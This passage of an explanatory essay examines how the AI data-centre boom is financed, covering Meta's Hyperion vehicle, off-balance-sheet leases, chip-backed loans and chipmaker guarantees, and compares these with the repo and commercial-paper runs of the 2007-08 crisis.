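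The best-known example is Hyperion, a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. Meta owns 20 per cent of the venture and Blue Owl, an investment firm specialising in private credit, owns 80 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). The vehicle, Beignet Investor, raised about $27 billion by selling bonds that run for about 24 years. SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog, puts the whole project at $30 billion. On those figures the owners put in about $3 billion, so their leverage is 10 to 1 and a 10 per cent fall in the value of the campus would wipe out their stake.

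The bondholders would be in a weak position if the campus were their only protection. Under the terms Meta announced in October 2025, its lease runs for only four years from the end of construction, with options to renew. Meta could choose not to renew while most of the debt is still outstanding, and few other companies could use a site that size.

To reassure the bondholders, Meta gave the vehicle a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount. Suppose Meta leaves after eight years, when the vehicle still owes $20 billion and the campus is worth only $12 billion. Without the guarantee, the bondholders would lose $8 billion, or 40 per cent of what they were owed, but Meta has to cover that loss. Because the guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operation and is capped at $28 billion, slightly more than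 the original debt, the bondholders are in effect lending to Meta.

The debt nevertheless stays off Meta's balance sheet. Accounting rules require a company to include a vehicle's debts in its own accounts if it is the vehicle's "primary beneficiary", which depends partly on whether it directs the vehicle's most important activities. Meta decided that it does not direct them, at least during construction. It also records no liability for the guarantee (Shaping Tomorrow, *Off the Books*, 2026), which it discloses in the footnotes. Morgan Stanley's analysts warn that these conclusions could change if Meta became more likely to have to pay. The debt would then appear on Meta's books just as its AI plans were going badly.

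Meta pays for this flexibility. Furman, citing the BIS bulletin *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), reports that Hyperion's bonds yielded 2¼ percentage points more than US government bonds. On $27 billion, that is about $600 million a year more than the US government would have paid. Meta could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name, so it evidently values the right to leave, the lower reported debt, or both.

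The BIS note calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they work much like debt. The Straits Times' columnist, Sa-Pyung Sean Shin, thinks they show that a lesson of 2008 has been forgotten in the AI boom. The comparison is fair on accounting, since mortgage lenders also used special purpose vehicles. But the mortgage vehicles moved risk away from the lenders that made the loans, while Meta's guarantee returns most of Hyperion's risk to Meta. Meta can probably bear that risk, since the full $28 billion is about a fifth of what it plans to spend on capital projects in 2026.

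### Leases that have not started

Hyperion is a small part of hyperscalers' lease commitments. When a hyperscaler signs a lease on an unfinished building, the rent doesn't count as a liability until the lease starts, but the developer can take the signed lease to a lender right away.

Moody's counted $662 billion of these future leases at the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, more than the total debt it attributed to them, according to Shaping Tomorrow. FactSet's figure for mid-2026 is about $820 billion. By September Morgan Stanley had counted $1.1 trillion, including Nvidia's leases. Microsoft had committed to $329 billion of that, Meta to $279 billion and Oracle to $261 billion. The three counts aren't strictly comparable, but the commitments are growing fast.

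These totals somewhat overstate the burden because they add up many years of future rent. A promise to pay $100 billion in 15 equal yearly instalments is worth about $65 billion today at 6 per cent interest. The company also gets to use the building, and the danger is that it will have to keep paying after it no longer needs the space. Oracle's new leases run for 15 to 19 years, but its main contract with OpenAI lasts about five, according to press reports. After that, Oracle will need OpenAI to renew or another customer to take the space.

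Accounting choices make these promises harder to compare. Microsoft recently raised the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, so many of its leases are now classed as operating leases instead of finance leases. Microsoft counts finance leases in its capital spending but leaves out operating leases. Its reported capital spending will therefore look lower and its free cash flow higher, although it will pay the same rent.

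The largest totals include orders for equipment as well as leases. Morgan Stanley counts $3.1 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments and guarantees at the hyperscalers, Nvidia and the chip designer Broadcom, and $770 billion of debt and leases on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure, including purchase commitments and backup credit, at slightly over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The $4 trillion is not all debt, since an order for chips that a company will use and resell as computing power is an ordinary business expense. If demand falls short, however, all the commitments become problems at the same time.

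### Loans that need another loan

Many data centres are built by developers rather than by large technology companies such as Meta. A developer typically finds one large tenant, the "anchor", and uses its promised rent to get a construction loan. Once the building is finished, the developer replaces the construction loan with an ordinary property loan, which a bank may bundle into mortgage-backed securities, as The American Prospect (2025) describes with some alarm.

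The main risk is that a data centre's owner may be unable to replace a loan when it comes due. Suppose one brings in $60 million a year after costs. If investors accept a yearly return of 6 per cent, it is worth $60 million / 0.06, or $1 billion, and an $800 million loan looks safe. When the loan comes due five years later, the tenant has paid every month, but investors have become nervous about AI and want 8 per cent, so the building is now worth $750 million. No careful lender will advance $800 million against it, so the owner has to find more money or hand the building over to the lender.

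Subprime borrowers had the same problem when their starter rates ended, because they too relied on a price that someone else would set later. The developer has somewhat better odds, since its rent covers the interest and a lender would usually rather extend a performing loan than own a data centre. Still, loans to AI companies tend to be short. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit loans to them last 4.7 years on average, about the same as loans to other borrowers. Their sample includes software and data companies as well as data centres.

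The lease may also protect a lender for less than its full term. The BIS said in its June annual report that long contracts between developers and hyperscalers can contain exit clauses, according to Wallstreetcn. Chicago Booth gives the example of a ten-year contract that the customer can cancel after 90 days.

### Lending against chips

Neoclouds have no advertising business to fall back on, so their lenders want collateral. Typically a neocloud signs up a customer, has a subsidiary buy the chips the customer needs, and pledges the chips and the contract to a lender. The customer's payments go towards the loan before the neocloud gets anything. If the customer stops paying, the lender can take and sell the chips.

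When AI companies borrow against chips and customer contracts, the contracts probably matter more to lenders. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays about 7 per cent on 96 per cent of its debt because most of its customers have top credit ratings. Buyers of its unsecured bonds, which have no chips or contracts behind them, want 15 to 16 per cent. Borrowing $1 billion at that higher rate would add at least $80 million a year in interest.

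How well the chips protect the lender depends on how fast they lose value compared with how fast the borrower repays. Suppose a neocloud buys chips for $100 and borrows $80 of that, which it repays over five years at $16 a year, plus interest. The chips might lose $20 of value every year, or they might lose 40 per cent of their remaining value every year.

| End of year | Still owed ($) | Chips' value, losing $20 a year ($) | Chips' value, losing 40% a year ($) |
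|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 64 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 48 | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 40 | 21.60 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 12.96 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 7.78 |

If the chips lose $20 of value a year, they are worth more than the debt until the last payment clears it. If they lose 40 per cent of their remaining value each year, they are worth less than the debt from the end of the first year until that last payment. The shortfall is largest after two years, when a lender that seized the chips would recover $36 of the $48 it was owed.

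A lender that expects the faster decline can protect itself by shortening the loan. If the neocloud repays the same $80 in three equal yearly payments, it owes $53 after one year and $27 after two, and the chips are always worth enough to cover the debt. This requires the neocloud to earn more each year. The lender can also keep the five-year term and lend only $54, which requires the neocloud to put in more of its own money. Chip lenders at least plan for their collateral to lose value, unlike subprime lenders, who needed house prices to rise.

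### How long chips last

CoreWeave spreads the cost of its chips over six years in its accounts. Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against subprime mortgages before 2008, argues, much as Chancellor does, that the technology companies assume their chips will last too long and so report too much profit. The five hyperscalers will spend about $380 billion on processors and servers alone in 2026, by FactSet's figures. Spread over six years, that is an expense of $63 billion a year, and over three years it is $127 billion a year.

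Market prices so far are consistent with the longer estimates of how long AI chips stay useful. FactSet reported in July 2026 that rents and second-hand prices were holding up well even for Nvidia's H100 and A100 chips, which came out three to six years earlier. These prices show that chips can keep value beyond three years, but FactSet attributes this partly to the current shortage of computing power.

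Lenders also need to know what the chips would sell for after a default, which is a different question from how long they stay useful. A chip can do useful work for six years and still lose 40 per cent of its resale value every year, so CoreWeave's accounts and a nervous lender could both be right. Neoclouds are most likely to default when customers want less computing power, which is also when other owners are selling chips. The rental evidence comes from a period of strong demand, so it is good evidence against Burry's complaint about profits today but fairly weak evidence about what lenders would recover in a bust.

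The question is becoming more important because computing equipment makes up a growing share of the hyperscalers' capital spending. It will be about 60 per cent in 2026, up from 43 per cent in 2022, according to FactSet. Buildings, land and power connections, which last longer, make up much of the rest.

### When the chipmaker guarantees the chips

Chip companies have begun to take on this risk. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a $6.3 billion deal to buy, until early 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell. CoreWeave's lenders can count on some income from the chips even if its customers leave.

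In a larger deal that followed in June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a special purpose vehicle to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity. The vehicle buys chips made by Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, and the company doesn't record the debt as its own. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle sells the chips, and Broadcom has promised to cover any shortfall.

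Broadcom's promise protects only the senior lenders. Suppose the vehicle still owes $20 billion to senior lenders and $5 billion to junior ones when Anthropic defaults, and the chips sell for $8 billion. The senior lenders take the $8 billion and Broadcom pays them the other $12 billion. The junior lenders get nothing. Chicago Booth describes the senior notes as a claim on Broadcom's promise and the junior notes as a claim on chips. The senior lenders accepted an interest rate close to what Broadcom pays on its own debt.

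Broadcom designs AI chips, so an AI slump bad enough to bankrupt Anthropic would probably hurt Broadcom's sales too. Chicago Booth compares Broadcom with the bond insurers that guaranteed mortgage securities before 2008 and were weakest when investors needed them. The comparison seems right that Broadcom would be weaker when its guarantees were needed, but Broadcom also has a large, profitable business outside the guarantees, which the bond insurers mostly lacked. Meta's promise to Hyperion's bondholders is better protection than Broadcom's guarantees, because Meta would still earn money from advertising on Instagram after an AI bust.

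Broadcom and Nvidia have both announced vehicles of this kind for AI labs that have no credit rating. Each additional vehicle a chipmaker guarantees makes all of its guarantees worth less, because the same slump would trigger them all.

### Data centres in slices

An owner of several finished data centres can pool them in a vehicle and sell tranches paid from the rents, as in a mortgage security. MUFG expected securitised debt to supply $150 billion, or about 5 per cent, of the $2.9 trillion that companies would spend on data centres around the world between 2025 and 2028. That $150 billion is still small next to the roughly $700 billion of mortgage CDOs.

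Some people seem to want to go further. AINauten's news digest *Private Credit Markets Face AI Debt Exposure Challenge* reports that in August 2026 Nvidia tried to calm credit markets by offering its computing power "as a form of securitization". People were also discussing "collateralised compute obligations" that month. It isn't clear whether these are the same product, or how either would work in detail. A simple version would pool contracts in which customers promise to pay for computing time, and sell investors the right to those payments.

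Despite its CDO-like name, a compute obligation backed by a pool of contracts is closer to an ordinary mortgage-backed security. It would be as dangerous as a mortgage CDO if its pool contained the junior tranches of other data-centre deals. If it held only contracts with hyperscalers, its senior tranche would be about as safe as the hyperscalers.

### Compared with a pool of mortgages

The Citigroup security of 2006 held 4,499 mortgages, and the tranches below its senior ones could absorb losses of about 22 per cent. A data-centre security with the same protection might hold five equal buildings, two of them let to the same AI company. If that company failed and the two buildings sold for half of what the owner had borrowed against them, the pool would lose half of 40 per cent, or 20 per cent, which is nearly all the protection. About 1,800 borrowers in the Citigroup pool would have had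 to default, at the same recovery rate, to cause the same percentage loss.

Having few borrowers has some advantages for a lender. An analyst can investigate five tenants, and those with publicly traded shares or bonds publish audited accounts. An analyst could not investigate 4,499 families, and their application forms were often false. If a tenant gets into trouble, the lender can renegotiate with it directly, which was very hard to do with thousands of homeowners whose loans belonged to investors around the world. The largest tenants are also far less likely to default than subprime borrowers were.

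A lender can't spread the risk by financing more data centres, because AI loans all depend on customers paying for a lot more AI, just as pooled mortgages were all exposed to a national fall in house prices. A fund could own a Microsoft bond, a loan to a neocloud, a share of a Texas data centre and a tranche of a chip-leasing vehicle, and find that all four rely on spending by OpenAI and Anthropic. FactSet lists dependence on those two customers as a weakness across the hyperscalers.

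Chicago Booth points out that the provider can treat a long-term contract for computing power as a future sale, the customer as a commitment, and the lender as evidence that its loan will be repaid. If the customer cancels, the provider loses the sale and the lender loses the income meant to repay the loan. The BIS also worries that companies may be pledging the same asset to more than one lender. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

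## How mortgage losses became a run on the financial system

If a loan for a data centre goes bad, the lender loses money, and in most busts the damage to finance goes little further. In 2007 it kept spreading, and the size of the losses can't explain why. Banks wrote off several hundred billion dollars on American mortgages. Investors had lost trillions on American shares between 2000 and 2002, yet the recession then was mild and no big American bank failed.

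*Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* (Brunnermeier, 2009) illustrates the puzzle with a more recent comparison. American shares lost about $8 trillion in the year after October 2007, roughly 40 times the total mortgage losses estimated in autumn 2007, which were around $200 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the estimate proved too low and the banking crisis itself caused part of the fall in shares. The dot-com crash illustrates the same point without that complication.

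Many of the firms that held mortgage securities in 2007 had borrowed nearly all the money to buy them, and much of that debt was due the next day. Most shareholders in 2000 owned their shares outright, so they lost money when prices fell but didn't have to sell.

### Borrowing overnight

Maturity mismatch means borrowing for a short time to own something that pays back over a long time. Suppose a firm borrows $100 overnight at a yearly rate of 5 per cent and buys a mortgage security that pays 6 per cent. It earns $1 a year, provided somebody lends it $100 every working day. If nobody will lend to it one day, the firm has to sell the security for whatever it can get, even if all the homeowners are still paying their mortgages.

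Ordinary banks have always faced this risk, since they lend for decades and let depositors take their money out at any time. If depositors doubt a bank, the first to withdraw get all their money and the last may get very little, so it makes sense to run. Deposit insurance largely ended such runs in the United States after the 1930s, because insured depositors have no reason to hurry. But in 2007 it generally covered only $100,000 per depositor, far too little for a company that needed to keep $50 million somewhere for a few days.

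Many of these large lenders used repo instead. In a repo, or repurchase agreement, a firm sells a security and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day, for slightly more. This is in effect a very short loan with the security as collateral. Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, give the example of a bank that sells a security worth $100 for $80 and agrees to buy it back for $88. The interest rate is 10 per cent, and the haircut, the gap between the collateral's value and the loan, is 20 per cent. If the bank fails, American bankruptcy law lets the lender sell the security at once instead of waiting with the other creditors. These protections make a repo look almost as safe to the lender as an insured deposit.

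By 2007 the largest American investment banks were funding roughly half their assets with repo, and the share funded overnight had about doubled since 2000. The court-appointed examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy wrote that the bank had to borrow "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars" in this market each day to open for business.

Commercial banks did something similar through special purpose vehicles, which bought mortgage securities and other long-term loans. The vehicles paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a kind of IOU that lasted 90 days on average. The main buyers were money market funds, which hold very safe short-term debt and promise savers that every dollar invested will stay worth a dollar. The vehicles had to sell new paper every few months to repay the old, and the banks that set them up promised to lend them the money if they couldn't.

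A bank had to hold capital of at least 8 per cent against loans on its own books, or $80 million for $1 billion of loans. If it moved the loans to a vehicle and promised the vehicle a credit line, it had to hold far less. If the promise was informal, it had to hold none, though its risk was much the same.

### A 1 per cent fall at 30 to 1

Leverage makes a small loss dangerous to a firm that borrows like this. If a bank has $30 of assets, funded by $1 of its own money and $29 of debt, a 1 per cent fall in the value of its assets leaves them worth $29.70 and cuts its equity to $0.70. Its leverage rises from 30 to more than 42.

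If the bank's lenders will accept leverage of no more than 30 to 1, $0.70 of equity supports only $21 of assets. The bank has to sell $8.70 of assets and use the money to repay debt. A 1 per cent fall in the price of its assets has forced it to sell 29 per cent of them.

A firm with leverage of 2 to 1 barely notices the same fall. It starts with $2 of assets and $1 of equity, which become $1.98 and $0.98. To return to 2 to 1 it needs assets of $1.96, so it sells 2 cents' worth, or 1 per cent. In general:

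share of assets sold = (leverage − 1) × fall in price

In Brunnermeier's example, an investor leveraged 10 to 1 owns $100 million of assets that fall in value by 5 per cent. He finds that the investor must sell $45 million of assets, which matches the 45 per cent (9 × 5) given by the formula.

These sales lower the price for everyone else who holds the securities. If one bank sells, other investors may absorb the securities easily, but in 2007 many firms had bought similar securities with similar leverage and had to sell them at the same time. Suppose each bank's sale of $8.70 pushes the price down by another 0.5 per cent, and later sales push it down in proportion. The bank then sells a further $3 of assets in the second round and about $0.90 in the third. By the time the selling ends, it has sold about $13 of its original $30 and lost 45 per cent of its equity. If the first sale instead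 pushes the price down by 1 per cent, the bank ends up selling nearly two-thirds of its assets and losing two-thirds of its equity.

In a fire sale, forced selling pushes prices down, which forces others to sell. Each bank takes the market price as given when it decides how much to borrow and ignores the harm its own sales would do to the others. Brunnermeier calls this the main reason for regulating banks.

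A bank could avoid selling assets by issuing new shares. With $0.30 of new equity, the bank in the example would be nearly back where it started. But new equity in a weak bank mostly benefits its lenders by making their loans safer, so investors will pay little for the shares. Issuing shares also makes a bank look desperate, which is partly why Lehman decided against a large share issue in 2008. Other big American banks raised more than $38 billion from foreign governments' investment funds between November 2007 and mid-January 2008, but their losses soon exceeded that amount.

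### When lenders want bigger haircuts

The example assumed that lenders would keep accepting leverage of 30 to 1, but in practice the haircut limits leverage. With a 5 per cent haircut, the bank must fund $5 of every $100 itself, so its leverage can't exceed 20 to 1. A 10 per cent haircut limits it to 10 to 1.

Suppose the bank's lenders react to the 1 per cent fall by raising the haircut from 3⅓ to 5 per cent. The bank's $0.70 now supports only $14 of assets, so it has to sell $15.70, over half of what it holds. At 10 per cent it would have to sell $22.70 and keep $7. The extra sales lower the price again, which makes lenders more nervous, and they raise haircuts further.

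Lenders don't become more generous after a fire sale, even though a price that has fallen too far will probably recover. Brunnermeier gives three reasons. A sudden fall may be a sign of more violent swings to come. Lenders worry that borrowers have sold their good securities and are offering the bad ones as collateral. And many lenders estimate risk from recent price movements, so a crash makes the collateral look riskier.

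Firms often sold assets other than the securities that had caused the trouble. Many CDO tranches hardly traded, and a firm that sold one at a low price would have had to mark down all the similar tranches it still owned. It made more sense to sell assets that traded easily, which helped spread losses from subprime mortgages to assets that had no connection with housing.

Investment funds can suffer runs for a similar reason. Suppose 100 people each put $1 million into a fund that holds $50 million in cash and $50 million of securities that it could sell in a hurry for only $30 million. If everyone asks for their money at once, the first 50 get $1 million each, and the other 50 share $30 million, or $600,000 each. Even an investor who thinks the securities are sound should try to be among the first 50.

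### August 2007

Subprime defaults began to worry investors in February 2007, and in June two hedge funds run by Bear Stearns couldn't meet their lenders' demands for more collateral. On 10 July Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, explained why his bank was still lending freely: "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance".

At the end of July 2007, an investment vehicle belonging to IKB, a small German bank, could no longer sell its commercial paper, and IKB could not provide the loans it had promised the vehicle. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors withdrawing from three funds because it could not work out what the funds' securities were worth. Between 8 and 10 August the average interest rate on asset-backed commercial paper rose from 5.39 to 6.14 per cent, and many buyers would not lend at any rate.

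Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2009) report in *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis* that the market for asset-backed commercial paper shrank by $350 billion in the last five months of 2007, and they give this contraction a central part in turning worries about mortgages into a global crisis. In the journal version (2013), they found that a third of the programmes that issued the paper suffered a run within weeks. The runs were related to the risks of each programme as well as to the state of the wider market, which suggests that lenders distinguished somewhat between good and bad borrowers, even in a panic.

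Banks then grew wary of lending to each other. Each bank had promised money to its vehicles and didn't know how much they would need, or whether it could borrow in an emergency, so it kept its cash. Gorton and Metrick track this with the gap between the interest rate on three-month loans between banks and the overnight rate that markets expected over the same period. The gap is normally tiny because it mainly measures the chance that the borrowing bank will fail. It was about 0.08 percentage points in the first half of 2007, 0.4 on 9 August and 0.96 a month later. On a three-month loan of $1 billion, the extra interest rose from $200,000 to $2.4 million.

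Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that depended on this market, could not replace its borrowing and turned to the Bank of England for help. Depositors then queued to withdraw their savings in the first run on a British bank in more than a century.

### Bear Stearns and Lehman

Bear Stearns was the smallest and most heavily indebted of the large investment banks that held many mortgages. In early March 2008 the hedge fund Carlyle Capital failed to meet demands for more collateral. Its lenders seized its Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bonds and sold some, which lowered the price of similar bonds. Bear owned many of those bonds and had also lent money to Carlyle.

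On 11 March the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend government bonds to investment banks, and some traders wrongly took this as a sign that the Fed knew one of the banks was in trouble. That evening a hedge fund asked Goldman Sachs to take over a contract, which would increase the amount Bear Stearns owed Goldman. Goldman agreed the next morning, but a rumour had already spread that it had refused. Hedge funds withdrew the money they kept with Bear, and repo lenders stopped lending to it. JPMorgan Chase agreed that weekend to buy Bear for $2 a share, which it later raised to $10. The shares had traded at about $150 less than a year earlier.

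Bear's actual losses had not changed much in those few days. A misunderstanding about one contract could matter so much because the bank relied on lenders who could withdraw their money overnight without a loss. Bear was not necessarily healthy, and the rumour was plausible because outsiders couldn't tell what its mortgages were worth.

Lehman narrowly survived that spring. By September nobody would buy it without a government guarantee, which the authorities refused, and it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Reserve Primary Fund, one of the oldest money market funds, announced that its shares were worth 97 cents instead of a dollar. It had put just over 1 per cent of its money into Lehman's debt. Its investors eventually got back about 99 cents on the dollar, so the loss that set off the panic was very small.

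Money market funds were especially prone to runs because they paid departing investors a full dollar a share. If a fund's assets are worth 99 cents a share and investors holding half the shares withdraw at $1, the remaining investors have 98 cents a share left. Investors rushed to leave similar funds until the US Treasury guaranteed them. To meet withdrawals, the funds stopped buying commercial paper, including paper issued by banks and companies that had nothing to do with subprime mortgages.

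Banks also began to doubt the firms on the other side of their trades. Suppose A owes B $10 million, B owes C $10 million and C owes A $10 million. The debts cancel out, so nobody needs cash as long as everyone trusts the others or somebody can see the whole circle. But if each firm sees only its own contracts and demands collateral, each has to find $10 million. Bear Stearns alone had about 150 million trades outstanding. In the week after Lehman failed, the large investment banks bought insurance against each other's default, and the price of that insurance, already high, almost doubled.

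The gap between the two interest rates that Gorton and Metrick follow peaked at 3.64 percentage points on 10 October, which raised the extra cost of that $1 billion three-month loan to $9.1 million. Ordinary companies and state and local governments also found it harder to borrow.

Schroth, Suarez and Taylor list three main runs. Investors ran on asset-backed commercial paper from July 2007, on repo from September 2007 and on money market funds in September 2008. Hardly any depositors queued in these runs. Even at Washington Mutual, an ordinary savings bank that failed in September 2008, most customers withdrew their money electronically.

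### How large was the run on repo?

Gorton and Metrick think repo was at the centre of the crisis. They obtained the haircuts that a large, highly rated dealer bank agreed with similar banks for nine kinds of collateral, none of them US government debt. In the first half of 2007 every haircut was zero, so a strong bank could borrow the full value of a CDO tranche. The figures below are averages for each period, and the last column includes January 2009.

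| Collateral | Early 2007 (%) | Late 2007 (%) | 2008 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bonds rated BBB+ to AAA | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Securities backed by car loans, credit cards and student loans | 0 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| Mortgage securities rated AA or AAA | 0 | 1.8 | 17.1 |
| CDOs rated AA or AAA | 0 | 8.3 | 53.5 |
| Subprime and other asset-backed securities without a market price | 0 | 7.7 | 68.0 |
| Average of all nine kinds | 0 | 3.9 | 27.2 |

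The average haircut reached nearly 50 per cent at the height of the panic. A haircut of 17.1 per cent allows leverage of just under 6 to 1 on the asset, and one of 53.5 per cent allows less than 2 to 1. Lending against some collateral stopped altogether, which Gorton and Metrick count as a haircut of 100 per cent.

They argue that a rise in haircuts is the modern equivalent of depositors withdrawing cash. If banks borrow $10 trillion through repo with no haircut and the average haircut rises to 20 per cent, the banks must suddenly find $2 trillion. The $10 trillion figure comes from rough estimates of the whole American repo market, because nobody collected complete data.

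Gorton and Metrick's most interesting evidence comes from securities backed by credit cards and student loans, which had no direct connection with house prices. The interest rate on the best credit-card securities was slightly below the rate that banks paid each other in early 2007, and it peaked at 5.5 percentage points above that rate. Gorton and Metrick also compared weekly changes in the yields of 176 kinds of American bonds without subprime exposure. About two-thirds moved with the measure of stress between banks, while an index of subprime prices explained the changes no better than chance. This fits the theory that the trouble spread through the banks rather than directly from housing, although Gorton and Metrick describe it only as a correlation. The same bad news could have frightened banks and bond buyers independently.

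The haircuts are weaker evidence of a run than they look. They show the terms of lending, but not how much lending stopped. The average gives rarely used kinds of collateral the same weight as common ones. The $2 trillion example applies one haircut to all collateral, though much repo lending was against government bonds. ICMA, the trade body for international bond dealers, also says the calibration of Gorton and Metrick's model has fundamental flaws. ICMA has an interest in the matter, because the work encouraged regulators to propose minimum haircuts.

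Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014), in *Sizing Up Repo*, collected missing data on repo loans made by money market funds and securities lenders, which are large institutions that lend out shares and bonds and invest the cash they receive in return. Together, these lenders provided more than half of the repo lending that brought outside cash into the system. Before the crisis, their repo loans financed only about 4 per cent of asset-backed securities without government backing, or $196 billion, while asset-backed commercial paper financed 23 per cent.

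Between the middle of 2007 and the middle of 2009, short-term funding for these securities fell by $1.4 trillion. Commercial paper accounted for $662 billion of the drop and repo for $182 billion. Most of the rest came from funds and securities lenders selling or not replacing securities they had owned directly. Repo lending against the securities kept growing until Bear Stearns collapsed, then nearly vanished, falling to about $14 billion, but it had never been large enough to explain most of the lost funding.

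The lenders who left seem to have been avoiding risky collateral rather than particular banks. Their withdrawal still hit Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup very hard, which relied most on such collateral. The dealers that relied on it most also borrowed the most from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes. Krishnamurthy and his co-authors say it is hard to know whether losing repo funding weakened these banks or whether weak banks already had more trouble finding other funding.

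Their data leave out loans between dealers, and between dealers and hedge funds, the market where Gorton and Metrick observed haircuts. That market was probably larger than the one their data cover, but nobody had good figures for it. Both studies can therefore be right. Cash investors withdrew a fairly modest amount of repo money, while dealers sharply tightened the terms on which they lent to each other and to their clients. On the evidence available, the run on commercial paper was larger in dollars, but the run on repo was the one that could make an investment bank fail in a few days.

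This distinction affects where one would look for the next run. When investors stopped buying the vehicles' commercial paper, the commercial banks that had promised to support those vehicles had to absorb losses and supply cash. Anyone looking only at which banks relied on repo would have missed these banks.

The simple model of the spiral also overstates how far selling could go, because it leaves out buyers with room to borrow more, and there were some in 2007–08. According to research that Gorton and Metrick cite, commercial banks' total assets grew during the crisis, partly because customers drew on credit lines and partly because the banks took over assets that others were shedding. Emergency lending by the central bank also let firms avoid forced sales.

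### Bubbles with and without bank lending, 1870 to 2013

The crashes of 2000 and 2008 are too few to establish a rule. *Leveraged bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015) uses data on share prices, house prices and bank lending for 17 rich countries from 1870 to 2013. It defines a bubble as a rise in an asset's inflation-adjusted price unusually far above its trend, followed by a fall of about 15 per cent or more within three years. It also records whether bank lending during the boom grew faster or slower than that country's average.

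Share bubbles are common and usually pass without a banking crisis. In the data, 37 recessions since the Second World War followed a bubble in shares alone, and 7 of them (19 per cent) came with a financial crisis. Another 25 followed a housing bubble, sometimes alongside a share bubble, and 14 of those (56 per cent) came with a crisis. Of the 26 recessions that followed neither kind of bubble, 2 came with a crisis.

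They then tracked output per person for five years after each recession began, allowing for growth, investment, inflation, interest rates and the trade position at the start. The table adds their estimates for each kind of bubble to the path of a recession without one. Every figure is a percentage of output at the peak before the recession.

| Boom before the recession | Lowest point, 1870–2013 | Back above the peak in | After five years, 1870–2013 | After five years, since 1948 |
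|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bubble | −1.8 | Year 2 | +7.1 | +8.2 |
| Shares, slow bank lending | −2.3 | Year 3 | +4.7 | +7.3 |
| Shares, fast bank lending | −1.9 | Year 4 | +3.4 | +6.6 |
| Housing, slow bank lending | −2.0 | Year 4 | +3.1 | +3.9 |
| Housing, fast bank lending | −4.3 | Not within 5 years | −1.5 | +0.6 |

Over the whole period, a recession after a housing bubble with fast bank lending was more than twice as deep as one without a bubble. Five years later, output per person was still below its old peak, rather than the usual 7 per cent or so above. Housing bubbles with slow lending did roughly half as much harm by that point.

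Jordà and his co-authors conclude that credit is what makes some bubbles dangerous. Their evidence is strong for housing, and it holds when they exclude the years between the world wars or everything after 2006. The evidence is much weaker for shares. Since 1948, share bubbles with fast growth in bank lending have been followed by output only 1.5 percentage points lower after five years, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Some of the damage in the longer record probably comes from the 1929 share crash and the Depression.

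Taken literally, this is reassuring about AI, because shares are the asset whose price looks most inflated. But the study is weak evidence about a boom like this one. It has few cases of each kind, and its housing figures cover homes, not commercial buildings. Countries where banks lend freely also tend to have other problems, and the study's controls may not account for all of them.

The larger problem is the measure of credit. It covers loans to households and to companies outside finance from banks and similar institutions, such as savings banks and credit unions. It leaves out bonds, as well as the vehicles and investment banks at the centre of the 2008 crisis. The three authors acknowledge these omissions and say their figures understate how much lending grew in the United States and Britain before 2008.

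Telecoms companies borrowed heavily during the dot-com bubble, although it has been called "unleveraged". The economist Noah Smith points out, in an essay republished by Asia Times, that they borrowed mostly by selling bonds, so when they defaulted, investors took the losses and the banks were in no danger of collapse. American households had also not become much more indebted during the 1990s, so they had less debt to pay down afterwards. On this reading, who had lent the money mattered more than how much companies had borrowed.

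The measure of bank lending in *Leveraged bubbles* would exclude most of the AI borrowing that Chicago Booth counts, because it does not cover hyperscalers' bonds or private credit. It would also exclude bank loans to private credit funds, because those funds are financial companies. Slow growth in American bank lending in 2026 would therefore not show that the AI boom was free of debt.

The omission could make today's boom look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The owners of Hyperion's bonds can sell them but can't demand repayment before about 2049, so there can be no run on the vehicle itself. A fund that owned the bonds could still face a run if it had borrowed overnight to buy them or had promised its investors that they could withdraw their money at short notice.

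## Who holds AI debt and how losses could spread

How much damage the roughly $1.1 trillion of AI debt could do depends a good deal on who owns it and how they paid for it. Public information on both is incomplete.

### The holders

The largest part of AI debt, about $520 billion, is the hyperscalers' own bonds. Mutual funds, insurers, pension funds and foreign investors all buy them, but nobody seems to have published how much each holds. Index funds hold a lot of them automatically, because a typical bond index weights each company by how much it owes. The business school IESE estimated in 2026 that debt linked to AI made up about 15 per cent of American investment-grade bonds, and that the five hyperscalers alone could pass 5 per cent of the index. At those weights, a saver with $10,000 in a fund that tracks the index would have lent about $1,500 to companies connected with AI, including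 $500 to the hyperscalers.

The hyperscalers also sell bonds in euros. The European Central Bank (ECB) attributes euro-area investors' direct exposure to AI to these sales, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

Chicago Booth estimates that private credit funds have lent AI companies about $200 billion. Most of these funds are closed, which means that investors can't withdraw their money for years. Wu (2026) reported in *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* that the BIS is uneasy about how loosely governments regulate this lending.

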